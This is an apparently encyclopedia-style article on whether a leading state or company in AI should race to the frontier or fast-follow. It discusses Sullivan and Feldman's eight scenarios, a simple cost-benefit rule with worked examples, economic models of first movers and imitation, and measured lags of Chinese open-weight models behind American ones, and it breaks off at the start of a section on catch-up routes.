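# Whether an AI Leader Should Race or Fast-Follow

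## What is the choice between racing and fast-following?

Racing and fast-following are two strategies for a state or company at or near the front of artificial intelligence (AI) development. An actor that races accepts extra cost and risk to try to reach each new capability first. An actor that fast-follows lets another actor get there first, then reproduces the result quickly and more cheaply. Economists have long studied this choice in ordinary markets. A first-mover advantage is what an actor gains by being first rather than second. A second-mover advantage is what it gains by letting another go first, such as cheaper development and lessons from the other's mistakes. In AI, the choice has become a matter of national strategy as well as business, mainly because of the rivalry between the United States and China.

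The frontier is the set of most capable AI systems at a given time. The leader is the actor at the frontier, and a follower is an actor behind the leader that is trying to catch up. At the end of 2026, the leaders are American companies. *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) ranks released models, with OpenAI and Anthropic in the top two places and Google in third. The Chinese followers include Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, which *China closes AI technology gap with the U.S.* (Chan and Castillo, 2026) describes as narrowing the American lead.

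How far a follower is behind the leader depends on the measure. The calendar lag is the time a follower needs to reach a capability after the leader has reached it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the best Chinese model about three months behind on public test scores, while *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the gap may reach nine months. Laboratories also hold unreleased models, so the true frontier may be ahead of the public one. The capability ratio is how many times more capable the leader is than the follower at one moment, on a stated measure. The calendar lag doesn't determine this ratio, because three months may make little difference when the frontier is moving slowly but more when it is moving fast.

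Diffusion, the spread of a capability from the leader to other developers, is different from adoption, the use of AI by firms, armed forces and public bodies. A country can be first to build a capability but slow to use it. The economics writer Sebastian Mallaby argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the “Singularity Delusion”* (2026) that the contest may depend less on who builds the smartest model first than on which country puts AI to work across its economy. The economist Jason Furman, interviewed in Sweet's *Who’ll win AI race?* (2026), likewise expects being first to matter only in some areas. If they are right, much of the value of AI does not depend on the choice between racing and following. The choice still matters for any capability that would let a rival do serious harm during a short lead.

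### Eight possible worlds

Whether a leader should race depends on facts about the future that nobody yet knows. Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman (2026) start from this uncertainty in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, published in Foreign Affairs on 27 January. Sullivan was US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Feldman is a law student who earlier built AI systems in the US government. They contend that confident policy arguments rest on hidden assumptions about how AI will develop, and they make those assumptions explicit with three yes-or-no questions.

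The first question is whether AI will reach superintelligence, by which they mean AI that far outpaces humans and can recursively improve itself by building better AI systems. The alternative is what they call "bounded and jagged" intelligence. Such systems might be superb at mathematics or coding but poor at judgement or physical tasks, and their progress would hit limits, at least for a while.

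Their second question is whether catching up is easy. A follower might steal or otherwise obtain a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone who has them run it. It might find clever ways to train on older hardware. Or it might use distillation, which is training a model on a stronger model's outputs to give it some of the stronger model's abilities. Even if the software is easy to copy, catching up is hard when frontier capability depends on proprietary chips, huge data centres, unusual datasets and experienced staff, which are harder to obtain.

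Finally, they ask whether China is racing to the frontier or putting its resources into using and exporting AI because it assumes it can imitate American breakthroughs later.

Three questions with two possible answers each give eight combinations, which Sullivan and Feldman treat as numbered worlds. Their advice about the frontier changes from one world to the next.

| World | Superintelligence possible? | Catching up | China | Advice to Washington about the frontier |
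|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Yes | Hard | Racing | Reach and secure the frontier first, perhaps through a national crash programme |
| Two | Yes | Hard | Not racing | Keep research spending high, but move at a pace that lets safety keep up |
| Three | Yes | Easy | Racing | Race defensively and build resilience |
| Four | Yes | Easy | Not racing | Holding back is somewhat more attractive, though still risky |
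| Five | No | Hard | Racing | Sustain research below emergency levels and put wide use first |
| Six | No | Hard | Not racing | Use a comfortable lead for safety and practical benefits |
| Seven | No | Easy | Racing | Innovate at least as fast as China and spread American systems abroad |
| Eight | No | Easy | Not racing | Let investment follow expected revenue and compete on deployment |

Sullivan and Feldman use "diffusion" to mean the spread and adoption of AI systems abroad, a wider sense than the spread of a capability among developers. Their "diffusion race" is therefore a contest for foreign users.

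They concede that the yes-or-no answers are a simplification. Catching up may be only somewhat hard, and China may take a middle path. The answers also affect one another: tighter export controls can make catching up harder, and Beijing's decision to race will depend partly on how fast it thinks AI is advancing and how easily it thinks it can copy. So they do not settle on one world. They want officials to choose the world that seems most likely, test each policy against it, and then check how badly the policy would fail in the others.

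### The case for racing when copying is easy

The dilemma is sharpest in World Three, where superintelligence is possible, catching up is easy and China is racing. Sullivan and Feldman describe this world as "all-out proliferation". Breakthroughs come fast and are quickly copied. Washington cannot keep a dangerous capability to itself for long, so its main task becomes preparing the country's networks, infrastructure, biosecurity and armed forces for attackers who will have it.

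If rivals can soon copy whatever a single national champion builds, having one adds little to security. Chip export controls have almost no effect if China has a viable alternative to American computing hardware, though they can still delay China if it copies through distillation, theft or shared know-how. An agreement with China to restrain development would still be hard to enforce, but it may be easier to reach than if copying were difficult, since both governments would fear terrorists or rogue states gaining the same capabilities.

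The argument about racing takes up one short paragraph of the article. Its steps are these:

1. When others can copy easily, the gain from being first is brief.
2. Being second is dangerous even if it is brief, because it opens a window of vulnerability: a period in which a rival has a capability that one can neither match nor defend against.
3. If progress compounds, so that present capability raises the speed of further progress, an early start is worth more.
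4. Therefore a state should race, and should match each advance with new layers of security and resilience.

Sullivan and Feldman conclude that the "likely optimal path" is to race "defensively", which means staying at the frontier chiefly to avoid exposure and building up protection in step with capability. They assert the steps leading to this conclusion without deriving them. They also don't estimate how long the window would last, how much damage a rival could do in it, or what racing would cost.

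The caution is warranted, since the first premise counts against racing and the other two have to outweigh it. If copying a capability takes three months, whichever country leads has it to itself for three months. Under the first two premises, those months are a small benefit to the United States when it is ahead and a serious danger when it is behind. These can both be true, because a government may care much more about avoiding a crippling attack than about being able to launch one, and copying the attacker's tools afterwards does not undo the damage. But the danger depends on the capability. A rival that alone can break into power grids is a threat within days, while a rival that alone has an excellent translation system is hardly a threat at all.

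The third premise is in tension with the assumption that defines World Three. Even if the early mover starts up the curve first, a follower that can copy the leader's newest system also copies the leader's position on the curve and climbs from there. Compounding then favours the leader only if new gains arrive faster than old ones leak, or if some gains, such as computing capacity or experience with unreleased models, do not leak.

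The argument also has a gap before its conclusion. Step 4 joins two policies, staying at the frontier and building defences, but a fast-follower could build defences without staying at the frontier. It could use the money it saved on research to secure hospitals, banks and power stations. Ruling that out requires another premise, perhaps that the leader sees a new danger earlier and can use its own frontier systems to defend against it. That is plausible, but Sullivan and Feldman do not argue for it.

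### What changes in the neighbouring worlds

Changing one assumption at a time shows roughly which premises matter most. If copying is hard, World Three becomes World One, where fast-following is barely an option because whoever arrives second may stay second for a long time. In the extreme case, recursive self-improvement makes the lead permanent, but Sullivan and Feldman don't start from that assumption. They expect something between an arms race and a space race, with a possible "Manhattan Project 2.0" that would mobilise public money and industry under military levels of secrecy. If the United States got there first, it would have to decide whether to stop others from following, a decision it would have to make very quickly in World Three, if at all.

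In World Four, copying is still easy, but China is not racing. The case for holding back is stronger here, especially if an American push to the frontier would itself set off proliferation. Sullivan and Feldman still regard restraint as risky, because China might race in secret or another actor might pull ahead. If the United States did go first, it could use its short lead to try to block others or to strengthen its own and its allies' defences.

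In World Seven, copying is easy and China is racing, as in World Three, but superintelligence is out of reach and progress eventually stalls. Even without runaway progress, Sullivan and Feldman still want the United States to innovate as fast as China or faster, so that Beijing cannot compromise American cybersecurity, biosecurity and military advantages. Their argument therefore rests mainly on the second premise, the danger of being exposed, and compounding strengthens a case they would make anyway. The comparison with World Four supports this reading, because the danger shrinks when no rival is trying to get ahead.

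Defending against a rival's AI is also a different task from controlling one's own AI, which a state in a hurry may neglect. Sullivan has pressed this point since the article appeared. At a Harvard forum in October 2026, he warned of a "race to the bottom" in which each side is too intent on winning to take steps on safety, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). He did not think China was ready to agree on pacing, which means deliberately limiting capability gains so that safety and defensive work can keep up, but he expected that the two countries would eventually have to negotiate.

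### A state's choice and a company's choice

A company faces a different calculation from the state discussed so far. It weighs the cost of going first against the revenue it can expect, and it does not normally have to worry that a competitor will attack it during the months it is behind.

Microsoft sees advantages in being second. In April 2025, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of its AI division, described a strategy of playing "a very tight second", according to NBC San Diego's *Microsoft AI chief Suleyman sees advantage in building models*. He said Microsoft would build models three or six months behind the frontier because waiting made them cheaper and avoided duplicating very expensive work. A year later, he told Albergotti (2026), in *Microsoft doesn’t mind following the leader on AI*, that this position gave Microsoft "an enormous advantage" because it could use preview versions of the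 world's best models in its products and to develop its own models.

Microsoft had not exactly chosen to follow, however. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported that its agreement with OpenAI had barred it from pursuing its own research on artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) and had capped the size of the models it could train. By June 2026, Semafor was describing the company as playing catch-up, building its own frontier models as it sought independence from OpenAI. Suleyman said that after six months of work it had matched the state of the art of a few months earlier. He also refused to let Microsoft distil other companies' models, although that is the cheapest way to follow.

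None of this transfers easily to a state. Microsoft could accept being second because the leading company was its partner and gave it early access. The United States and China have no such arrangement. Microsoft risked losing sales and depending on a supplier, which is serious for a business but is not a window of vulnerability in the military sense.

A state can also lead while many of its companies follow. Raschka found that the best American open-weight model (one whose developer publishes the weights), Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind the frontier, further back than the best Chinese one. Which American company is in front may matter little to Washington, but it matters a great deal to the companies and their investors.

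The interests of the country and its AI companies differ most in the worlds where copying is easy. Sullivan and Feldman expect investors in World Three to hesitate as copying wipes out profits, and they expect many frontier companies to fail. Yet they advise the country to keep research spending high and stay at the frontier in that world. The state would want companies to race when racing was least profitable, and Sullivan and Feldman do not settle who would cover the shortfall.

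The US government could not simply order AI laboratories to race or to stop. Sullivan and Feldman point out that it does not own them, cannot set their production targets, and cannot direct investment as Beijing can. Its influence is indirect. Export controls and investment restrictions hold back Chinese competitors, which in effect gives American firms a hidden subsidy. Tax credits, research grants, and decisions on permits and immigration affect where AI capacity grows, while government purchases create demand. Companies and investors also take official talk of AI leadership as a sign that favourable rules are coming. But the laboratories' interests can still diverge from the country's. For example, some firms would prefer to build their largest training sites overseas, where they see looser rules and cheaper energy.

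The security half of defensive racing depends on the same loose arrangement. In September 2026 President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as voluntary. The vice president presented the administration's approach as working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." American laboratories have commercial reasons to press ahead, but weaker reasons to pay for the country's protection, because much of the benefit goes to other people. A government that wants defensive racing will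 have to provide that protection itself or find a way to require the laboratories to do so.

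## What is being first worth when others can copy?

Sullivan and Feldman weigh a short lead against a short period of danger, but they put no numbers on either. A simple rule makes the comparison explicit. Take one new capability and two countries. One country is deciding whether to pay to get there first, and it expects its rival to get there if it holds back. Five quantities matter:

- **v** is what the country gains in each month that it alone has the capability.
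- **L** is the number of months before the rival copies it.
- **h** is what the country loses in each month that the rival alone has the capability.
- **M** is the number of months the country would need to copy the rival.
- **K** is the extra cost of going first instead of copying, including any extra risk.

Once both countries have the capability, neither has an edge over the other, so that outcome counts as zero. A country that races gains v for L months and pays K, which leaves it with vL − K. A country that follows loses h for M months, which leaves it with −hM. Racing is the better choice when the first result is higher than the second, which is the same as saying:

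vL + hM > K

The left side adds the value of the lead to the value of the exposure avoided.

Suppose, for illustration, that v and h are both 10 and K is 50, perhaps in billions of dollars. If each country needs three months to copy the other, the lead is worth 30 and the avoided exposure is worth another 30. The total of 60 exceeds 50, so the country should race. If each needs only two months, the total is 40 and the country should follow. Racing and following are equally good at two and a half months.

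Racing at three months still leaves the country 20 worse off, because it gains 30 and loses 50. It races because following would leave it 30 worse off.

The example also shows that easy copying weakens both reasons for racing, a point the verbal argument leaves out. When both sides can copy easily, leads are short, but a country that falls behind can also catch up quickly. Cutting both lags from three months to two lowered the value of the lead and the value of avoiding exposure by 10 each. With two-month lags, racing would be justified only if the monthly loss h were more than 15, or if the country were slower at copying than its rival.

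The rule spreads losses evenly over the months, so it understates the harm from an attack that does all its damage on the first day or that nobody can reverse. It holds v constant, although compounding progress might make a lead more valuable as it goes on. It leaves out catastrophes that would hit both countries. It also assumes that the rival will go first if the country does not. If the rival would do so only with probability p, the second term shrinks to p times hM. With three-month lags, racing is then worthwhile only if p is above two-thirds, which fits Sullivan and Feldman's view that holding back is more attractive when China is not racing.

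### When one side leaks more

So far we have assumed that both countries copy at the same speed. But an open society may leak more than a closed one, because its researchers publish and change employers freely and its companies sell access to their models worldwide. Its own lead (L in the rule) would then be short, and it would need a long time (M) to work out what a secretive rival had done.

The table keeps K at 50 and varies the rest.

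| Situation | v | h | L | M | Result of racing | Result of following | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both copy in three months | 10 | 10 | 3 | 3 | −20 | −30 | Race |
| Both copy in two months | 10 | 10 | 2 | 2 | −30 | −20 | Follow |
| Leaky country, secretive rival | 10 | 10 | 1 | 5 | −40 | −50 | Race |
| The same, with exposure worse than a lead is good | 5 | 15 | 1 | 5 | −45 | −75 | Race |
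| Secretive country, leaky rival | 5 | 15 | 5 | 1 | −25 | −15 | Follow |

Suppose a leaky country's rival can copy it in one month, while the country needs five months to copy its rival. If a month ahead is as valuable as a month behind is harmful, only the sum of the two lags matters, so this country is in the same position as one where both lags are three months. If being behind is the bigger concern, the leaky country has a much stronger reason to race, even though it gets almost nothing from its lead. This result is uncomfortable because the country is paying to go first when its rival will have the capability a month later.

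Each month that a country adds to L by protecting its laboratories therefore makes racing more attractive by v. If the country gets better at copying, perhaps by watching foreign research closely and keeping engineers and computing capacity in reserve, each month it takes off M makes following safer by h.

American advances in AI may not be easier to copy than Chinese ones. The best open-weight models in Raschka's comparison were Chinese, and M is close to zero for a model with published weights. American laboratories mostly keep their weights private. But Chinese developers publish theirs while they are behind, and a developer that had taken the lead would have less reason to give its advantage away.

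### Where a first-mover advantage comes from

Business researchers have studied the market version of v, L and K for decades. *First Movers Advantages* (Montgomery and Lieberman, 1988), the survey that set the terms for this research, reviews earlier theory and evidence but has no new data. It identifies three main sources of advantage. A pioneer can gain technological leadership by learning from experience or winning a patent race. It can also take scarce assets before anyone else does, and win customers who would later find it costly to switch.

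They also list four disadvantages of moving first. Late entrants can free-ride on the pioneer's spending, and they can wait until it is clear which technology works and what customers want. A major shift in technology can give them a new way into the market, and the pioneer may be too attached to its existing methods to respond.

Most of these factors fit the rule directly. Technological leadership and scarce assets lengthen L, while a break in the technology shortens it. Free-riding and settled uncertainty make copying cheaper than inventing, which raises K. The rule has no term for switching costs, which let a pioneer keep earning after a rival has matched its product. They may matter a lot to an AI company whose customers have built their work around one model.

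Twenty-two years later, in an encyclopedia entry titled *First mover advantage*, Lieberman (2010) was more guarded. He argued that a first-mover strategy will not last without at least one of four things: technology the pioneer can keep to itself, resources it can acquire before rivals do, switching costs, or network effects, where a product becomes more useful as more people use it. He thought acquiring resources early seldom gave a large advantage in practice. He also warned that technological leadership is hard to hold where progress is rapid, because rivals have more chances to leapfrog the leader. That warning applies well to AI, where progress is rapid.

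Evidence from companies suggests that being first brings little lasting advantage. UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs* reviews the research since 1988. Golder and Tellis found in 1993 that nearly half of market pioneers had failed and dropped out of researchers' samples, so later entrants were mistaken for pioneers. Boulding and Christen found in 2003 that being first lowered long-run profits on average. A 2016 study of European mobile operators found that 2G pioneers lost their market share and profit advantages when 3G arrived. Lieberman himself now says that "on balance, first-movers don't do well".

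These findings suggest that vL often does not cover K for companies. They can't settle the matter for a state, because a company in second place loses sales rather than security, so the findings include nothing like h. Lieberman also points out that strong firms may be more able to go first, so their later success may not come from having done so.

### Why the second mover sometimes earns more

Moving first can also change what a rival does next. Esther Gal-Or worked out in 1985 when this helps the leader and when it hurts, a result that Chuman restates in *Comparing Cournot and Stackelberg Duopoly* (2010). In Gal-Or's model, two identical players choose one after the other. Who earns more depends on the follower's reaction function, which gives the follower's best choice for each choice the leader might make. The leader earns more if the function slopes down, meaning that the follower does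 less when the leader does more, and the follower earns more if it slopes up.

For example, suppose two firms make the same product at no cost, and the price is 12 minus their combined output. If they choose output at the same time, each makes 4 units and earns 16. If one firm commits to its output first, it makes 6 units. The other firm then does best by making only 3, so the leader earns 18 and the follower earns 9.

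Now suppose they sell slightly different products and choose prices. Each sells 12 units, minus twice its own price, plus its rival's price. The leader charges about 4.29, and the follower undercuts it by charging about 4.07. The follower earns about 33.2 and the leader about 32.1. Both earn more than the 32 they would each earn if they set prices at the same time, but the follower gains more because it can see the leader's price before setting its own.

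Chuman adds that a follower whose reaction slopes down can still come out ahead if it cuts back by more than one unit for each extra unit the leader makes.

For AI, the corresponding question is whether a bigger American effort would lead China to cut back or push harder. Gal-Or's model raises this question but cannot answer it, since its players do not copy each other and being second carries no danger. A later paper, *First Mover Disadvantages with Private Information* (Gal-Or, 1987), is closer to the AI case. In its model, each firm knows something about demand that the other does not, so the follower can learn from the leader's output. The leader holds its output down to make demand look weak, but the follower can nearly always infer what the leader knows anyway, and over a wide range of conditions the follower does better. AI laboratories are in a similar position when they release a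 new kind of system, because competitors learn at no expense that the approach works and that people will pay for it.

### Races and waiting games

Gal-Or's model fixes in advance who moves first, but in AI, as in most technologies, each side chooses when to move, and the cost of moving may fall while it waits. *On the diffusion of new technology* (Reinganum, 1981) models two firms deciding when to adopt an invention that lowers their costs. Waiting loses profit, but it can make adoption cheaper. The firms commit to their adoption dates at the start, and they choose different dates.

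*Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) models firms that can watch each other and react. If adopting first is worth more than adopting second, each firm wants to adopt just before the other. Each expects this of its rival and plans to adopt earlier still, until the first adoption comes so early that going first is worth no more than going second.

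The decision rule can reproduce this logic. Keep v and h at 10 and both lags at three months, and suppose that K starts high and falls as computing gets cheaper. A country that cared only about the lead would wait until K fell to 30, the value of the lead. A country that also feared being second would move as soon as K fell to 60. At that point it would end up at −30 whether it went first or second, so fear of the rival would double what it was willing to spend without leaving it any better off than going second.

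Fudenberg and Tirole's result is for two firms that are alike, and the equalising of rewards does not necessarily hold for three or more. Even with two firms, if the gain from adopting first is small enough, both can wait and adopt late, with neither having a reason to move earlier. Easy copying could bring two countries closer to that case by shortening leads.

Imitation could also lead firms to wait for each other instead of racing. Katz and Shapiro (1987), in *R&D Rivalry with Licensing or Imitation*, studied two firms competing to develop an innovation that the loser may later license or imitate. Unlike Fudenberg and Tirole's firms, these two differ from each other. Because the loser can benefit from the winner's discovery, the usual results about research races may not hold. Katz and Shapiro found that industry leaders tend to develop minor innovations but will develop major ones only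 if imitation is difficult. Billette de Villemeur, Ruble and Versaevel (2014) note in *Innovation and imitation incentives in dynamic duopoly* that competition in this model can be either a race or a waiting game, in which each firm would like the other to go first and pay for development.

Under the rule, a waiting game begins when K exceeds vL + hM for both sides. Companies meet this condition more easily than hostile states do, because their h can be small or even negative. A company that gets a cheap copy of a rival's discovery may be better off than if nobody had made the discovery.

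*Dynamic competition and intellectual property rights in a model of product development* (2019), a later paper by the same three economists, Billette de Villemeur, Ruble and Versaevel, combines races and waiting games in one model. Two identical firms can each launch one version of a new product. The first to launch pays the cost of innovating and has the market to itself until the second pays the cost of imitating. Together the two then earn less than the first had earned alone. Demand grows over time but unpredictably.

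The model has a critical cost of imitation. When imitation costs much less than this, the second firm copies at once, so each firm waits in the hope of being second. When it costs much more, each firm rushes to be first and enjoy a period of monopoly. Nearer the critical cost, there are mixed cases. The industry earns most at exactly the critical cost, where neither firm gains by rushing or stalling. A government can therefore turn a waiting game into a race by making copying harder, through patents in the model or perhaps through laboratory security in AI.

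They also find that waiting is more likely when demand grows quickly and unpredictably, because it keeps valuable options open. Demand for AI seems to be growing this way, yet the leading American companies have not waited. Sullivan and Feldman describe many of them as betting on superintelligence and putting their resources into huge training runs. Either these companies think copying is harder than it looks, or they expect a prize large enough to justify heavy spending for even a short lead. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, by Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, shows that an arbitrarily small head start can be enough to drive rivals out of a patent race, depending on whether the firm behind can leapfrog the leader. Easy copying makes leapfrogging more likely, so it makes rivals less likely to drop out early.

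However, cheap copying does not always delay a technology. In *Imitation, patent protection and welfare*, Mukherjee and Pennings (2003) consider a firm deciding when to market an invention it already has. The invention has a limited life, and a rival can copy it for a fixed cost once it is on sale. The firm may delay release until too little time remains for a rival to recover the cost of copying.

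Suppose, ignoring interest, that a firm has a product with a life of 12 months and a patent for nearly all that time. The product earns 10 a month for a single seller, or 4 a month for each of two. If copying costs 60, a rival could never recover it, so the firm launches at once. If copying costs 30, the rival needs seven and a half months of sales to break even. By waiting four and a half months, the firm can keep the rival out and earn 75, against 48 if it launches immediately and shares the market. If copying costs only 10, the firm would have to wait nine and a half months to deter the rival and would earn 25, so it does better to launch immediately and let the rival copy.

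So in this model, moderately costly copying keeps a finished invention off the market. Part of the explanation is that the firm has already paid for its research. The model concerns when to release an invention, while the rule above concerns whether to pay for developing it. These are separate decisions for an AI laboratory, because distillation requires access to a system's outputs, and a laboratory can limit that access by keeping its best system for its own use.

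### The case for putting adoption first

All of these models assume that arriving first is worth something. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding thinks it usually adds much less to national power than people suppose. In RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025), he expects a "diffusion marathon", where diffusion means the spread of AI through an economy. An interview excerpted in Climateer Investing's *China vs. USA* (2026) describes this process as lasting decades. Ding argues that Washington is preparing for the wrong race, because national security officials picture a "sprint toward a clear finish line" in which the first country to build artificial general intelligence wins within a few years.

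Ding's evidence comes from earlier general-purpose technologies, meaning those that many industries can use. In ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, he credits Britain's Industrial Revolution to the slow spread of iron machinery and mechanisation throughout the economy, which he says Britain managed better than the Netherlands or France. Other accounts often credit cotton textiles, the fast-growing new industry. Masoud, summarising Ding in *Diffuse and Democratize* (2026), explains that the electric dynamo transformed American productivity only decades after its invention, once factories had reorganised and workers had retrained.

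Ding's argument is a reason to set v low. If firms need ten years to reorganise around a technology, having the best version to oneself for three months adds very little to national income. If v is 2 instead of 10, a three-month lead is worth only 6. If the harm from being behind is also mainly economic, h might be 2 as well. The total is then 12, far below the cost of 50, and the country should follow. K may also be higher than it looks, because money spent on reaching the frontier can't be used to train workers or modernise factories.

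But his history is less informative about the security part of h. A country that was second to get the dynamo did not have to worry that the first would use it to shut down its ports within a month. If a particular AI capability could do that kind of damage, h might be 20 even with v at 2. The total would then be 66, and the country should race for that capability but not for most others. AI may also spread faster than electricity did. Factories had to be rebuilt around electric motors, while a company can start using a new model on the day of its release, even if using it well takes much longer.

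When AI advances are easy to copy, fast-following works well alongside a focus on adoption. Masoud argues that if progress is fast and others can copy it, extra computing power gives at best a temporary advantage, and success depends on how well a country builds AI into its companies, armed forces and public services. If bottlenecks persist, control of chips and large data centres matters more. Masoud thinks it most likely that some capabilities will become cheap and common while others stay scarce.

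Other writers who stress adoption still think the frontier matters. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre describe five contests between the United States and China: innovation, military and intelligence use, economic use, control of the global technology base, and a race to the bottom on safety that both should avoid. They warn that first-mover advantage may not be decisive as frontier models become easier to obtain, and that victory will depend on who uses the technology best. They still want Washington to protect its lead with export controls and better security at laboratories. This position is reasonable if v is modest and h is substantial.

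### Who pays for the frontier?

Private investors may not pay for racing even where it is right for the country. In the first example, the country gains 60 for a cost of 50. Suppose, generously, that a company bearing the full cost could collect the full value of the lead. It would earn only 30, because the other 30 is the harm the country avoids by not being second, and nobody pays the company for that. It would lose 20 by going first, so it would rather wait.

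A government could close the gap with a subsidy of between 20 and 30, which would leave the company no worse off and cost the public less than the exposure it prevents. The government could also try to make copying harder. If L rose from three months to five, the lead would be worth 50 and the company would break even without a subsidy. Switching costs and network effects might also add to the lead's value by letting the company keep its customers after a rival had caught up.

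Sullivan and Feldman expect private money to be hard to attract in three of their four worlds where copying is easy. Where China is racing but superintelligence is out of reach, they think investors would probably put in too little because they would see "little defensible return". If superintelligence is possible, they think the surviving companies may be those with better ways of making money rather than better models. That would be bad for a government relying on the better models for its safety.

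Sullivan and Feldman see less reason for public money to fill the gap if China is not racing, and the rule gives the same answer. If a rival has no chance of getting ahead, the value of avoided exposure falls to zero. The lead alone is worth 30, less than the cost of 50, so a subsidy would not be justified. Sullivan and Feldman expect open-source models to dominate when China is not racing.

For now, companies betting on superintelligence are paying to develop frontier models themselves. Their investors presumably expect leads to last longer, or to be worth more, than the examples here assume. Those investors could quickly change their minds if rivals kept matching each new model within weeks, but losing their funding would not make it less dangerous to be second.

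## How long do followers take to catch up in AI?

While the United States is ahead, its own time to copy a rival (M in the decision rule) is mostly hypothetical. Researchers have measured something close to the rival's copying time (L) many times, and their estimates range from about two to ten months.

Most of these estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers keep the weights to themselves. Anyone can test both kinds. Since the best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American, the gap between them is an imperfect proxy for the gap between the countries. According to *2028* (2026), a policy paper from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, Chinese laboratories seem to be moving towards keeping their best models private. If so, open-weight lags make China look further behind than it is.

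Raschka counts the days between the release of a model's weights and the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as high on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale. On this measure, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, which is where the figure of about three months comes from. A follower's lag grows by a day every day until it releases a better model, so the result depends partly on the date of measurement. Lags at release for earlier models ranged from 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B to 130 for DeepSeek-R1.

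Other researchers use different tests. The research group Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 benchmarks in a general index, and its *Open-weight models* lists the findings over time. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a separate Epoch index for cybersecurity alone. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has its own security tests. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports how models performed on 70 short tasks and in attacks on simulated computer networks. One attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports results on three new networks with stronger security.

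| Measure | Source | Date | Lag of the best open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| General index | Epoch AI | October 2025 | About 3 months |
| General index | Epoch AI | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Short security tasks | AISI | July 2026 | 4 months |
| Attacks on simulated networks | AISI | July 2026 | Just under 7 months |
| Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | Epoch AI | September 2026 | About 7 months |
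| Cybersecurity index | Barry | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Progress Index | Raschka | December 2026 | About 3 months |
| Attacks on new simulated networks | AISI | December 2026 | About 5 months |

The last figure is the time from June, when Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, to November, when Moonshot published the weights of a model that performs about as well. AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so followers have moved closer in security, while the general lag that Epoch measures has grown a little. AISI treats its network results as weaker evidence than its short-task results because it has fewer networks and cannot tell whether a model that stalls lacks hacking skill or only the ability to sustain a long task.

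### Why the estimates differ

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in the summer of 2026, and estimates of its lag behind American models vary with the measure. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* reports that Kimi K3's benchmark scores matched those of American models launched 7 to 49 days earlier, but argues that these scores overstate the model's capabilities. Raschka's method gives a lag of 95 days. In CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, Chris McGuire cites a joint assessment by the American and British governments that put the model closer to six months behind in cyber capabilities.

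The measured gap depends partly on which tests go into an average. In late October 2026 Artificial Analysis changed its main index, adding real software engineering, scientific research tasks and more unpublished questions. Kimi K3.1 Pro had scored 55 on the old version, three points behind the leader, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026). On the new version it scored 47, against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2, and came twelfth, according to *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (Qi Ruifeng, 2026). American companies had released newer models in between, so the new tests do not account for the whole change. Qi, who runs an AI business in China, still thinks the revision is reasonable, because the ability to work alone on a long task now matters more than the ability to answer questions.

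Developers can also tune a model to a benchmark. If the questions are public, a model may have seen them or close variants in training, and its score then exaggerates how well it would do on unfamiliar work. *How far behind are open models?* found that open models were 4 to 6 months behind on nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on eight whose questions are secret. Tuning may not explain all of the difference, since the secret tests may also measure different skills.

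The choice of measure even affects whether the gap appears to be growing or shrinking. In the same analysis, the gap was smallest in January 2025, around the release of DeepSeek-R1. On Raschka's scale, R1 was further behind at launch than either Kimi K3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) gives a practical reason to prefer Raschka's account: nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas Kimi K3 can do many of the coding jobs that American companies sell.

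Followers also lag further in some domains than an average shows. A follower can be four months behind on a general index but seven months behind in cybersecurity, and the cybersecurity lag is more relevant to a window of vulnerability. This lag may be longer partly because American models often refuse to help with hacking, which leaves followers fewer answers to copy.

All these figures are based on release dates, but both leaders and followers have working models before they release them. Moonshot's customers could use Kimi K3.1 Pro from 23 October, twelve days before its weights came out. Counting from that date would cut its launch lag from 64 days to 52. Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected partners in April 2026. If a laboratory holds its models back for longer than its rivals do, its lead is longer than release dates show.

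Ahmed's nine-month figure, unlike everything in the table, is a forecast of how far Chinese models may fall behind under pressure from export controls and a crackdown on distillation. It might turn out to be right, but it does not contradict a measured lag of three months.

A single value of L would be misleading in the decision rule. Two to four months is reasonable for general ability on public tests, but four to seven months is better supported for offensive cyber capability. AISI's tests should carry more weight than general indexes when estimating the cyber lag, because they measure something closer to the harm in question.

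### How a follower catches up

Followers can catch up by several routes, and most use more than one. The routes differ in what they transfer to the follower.

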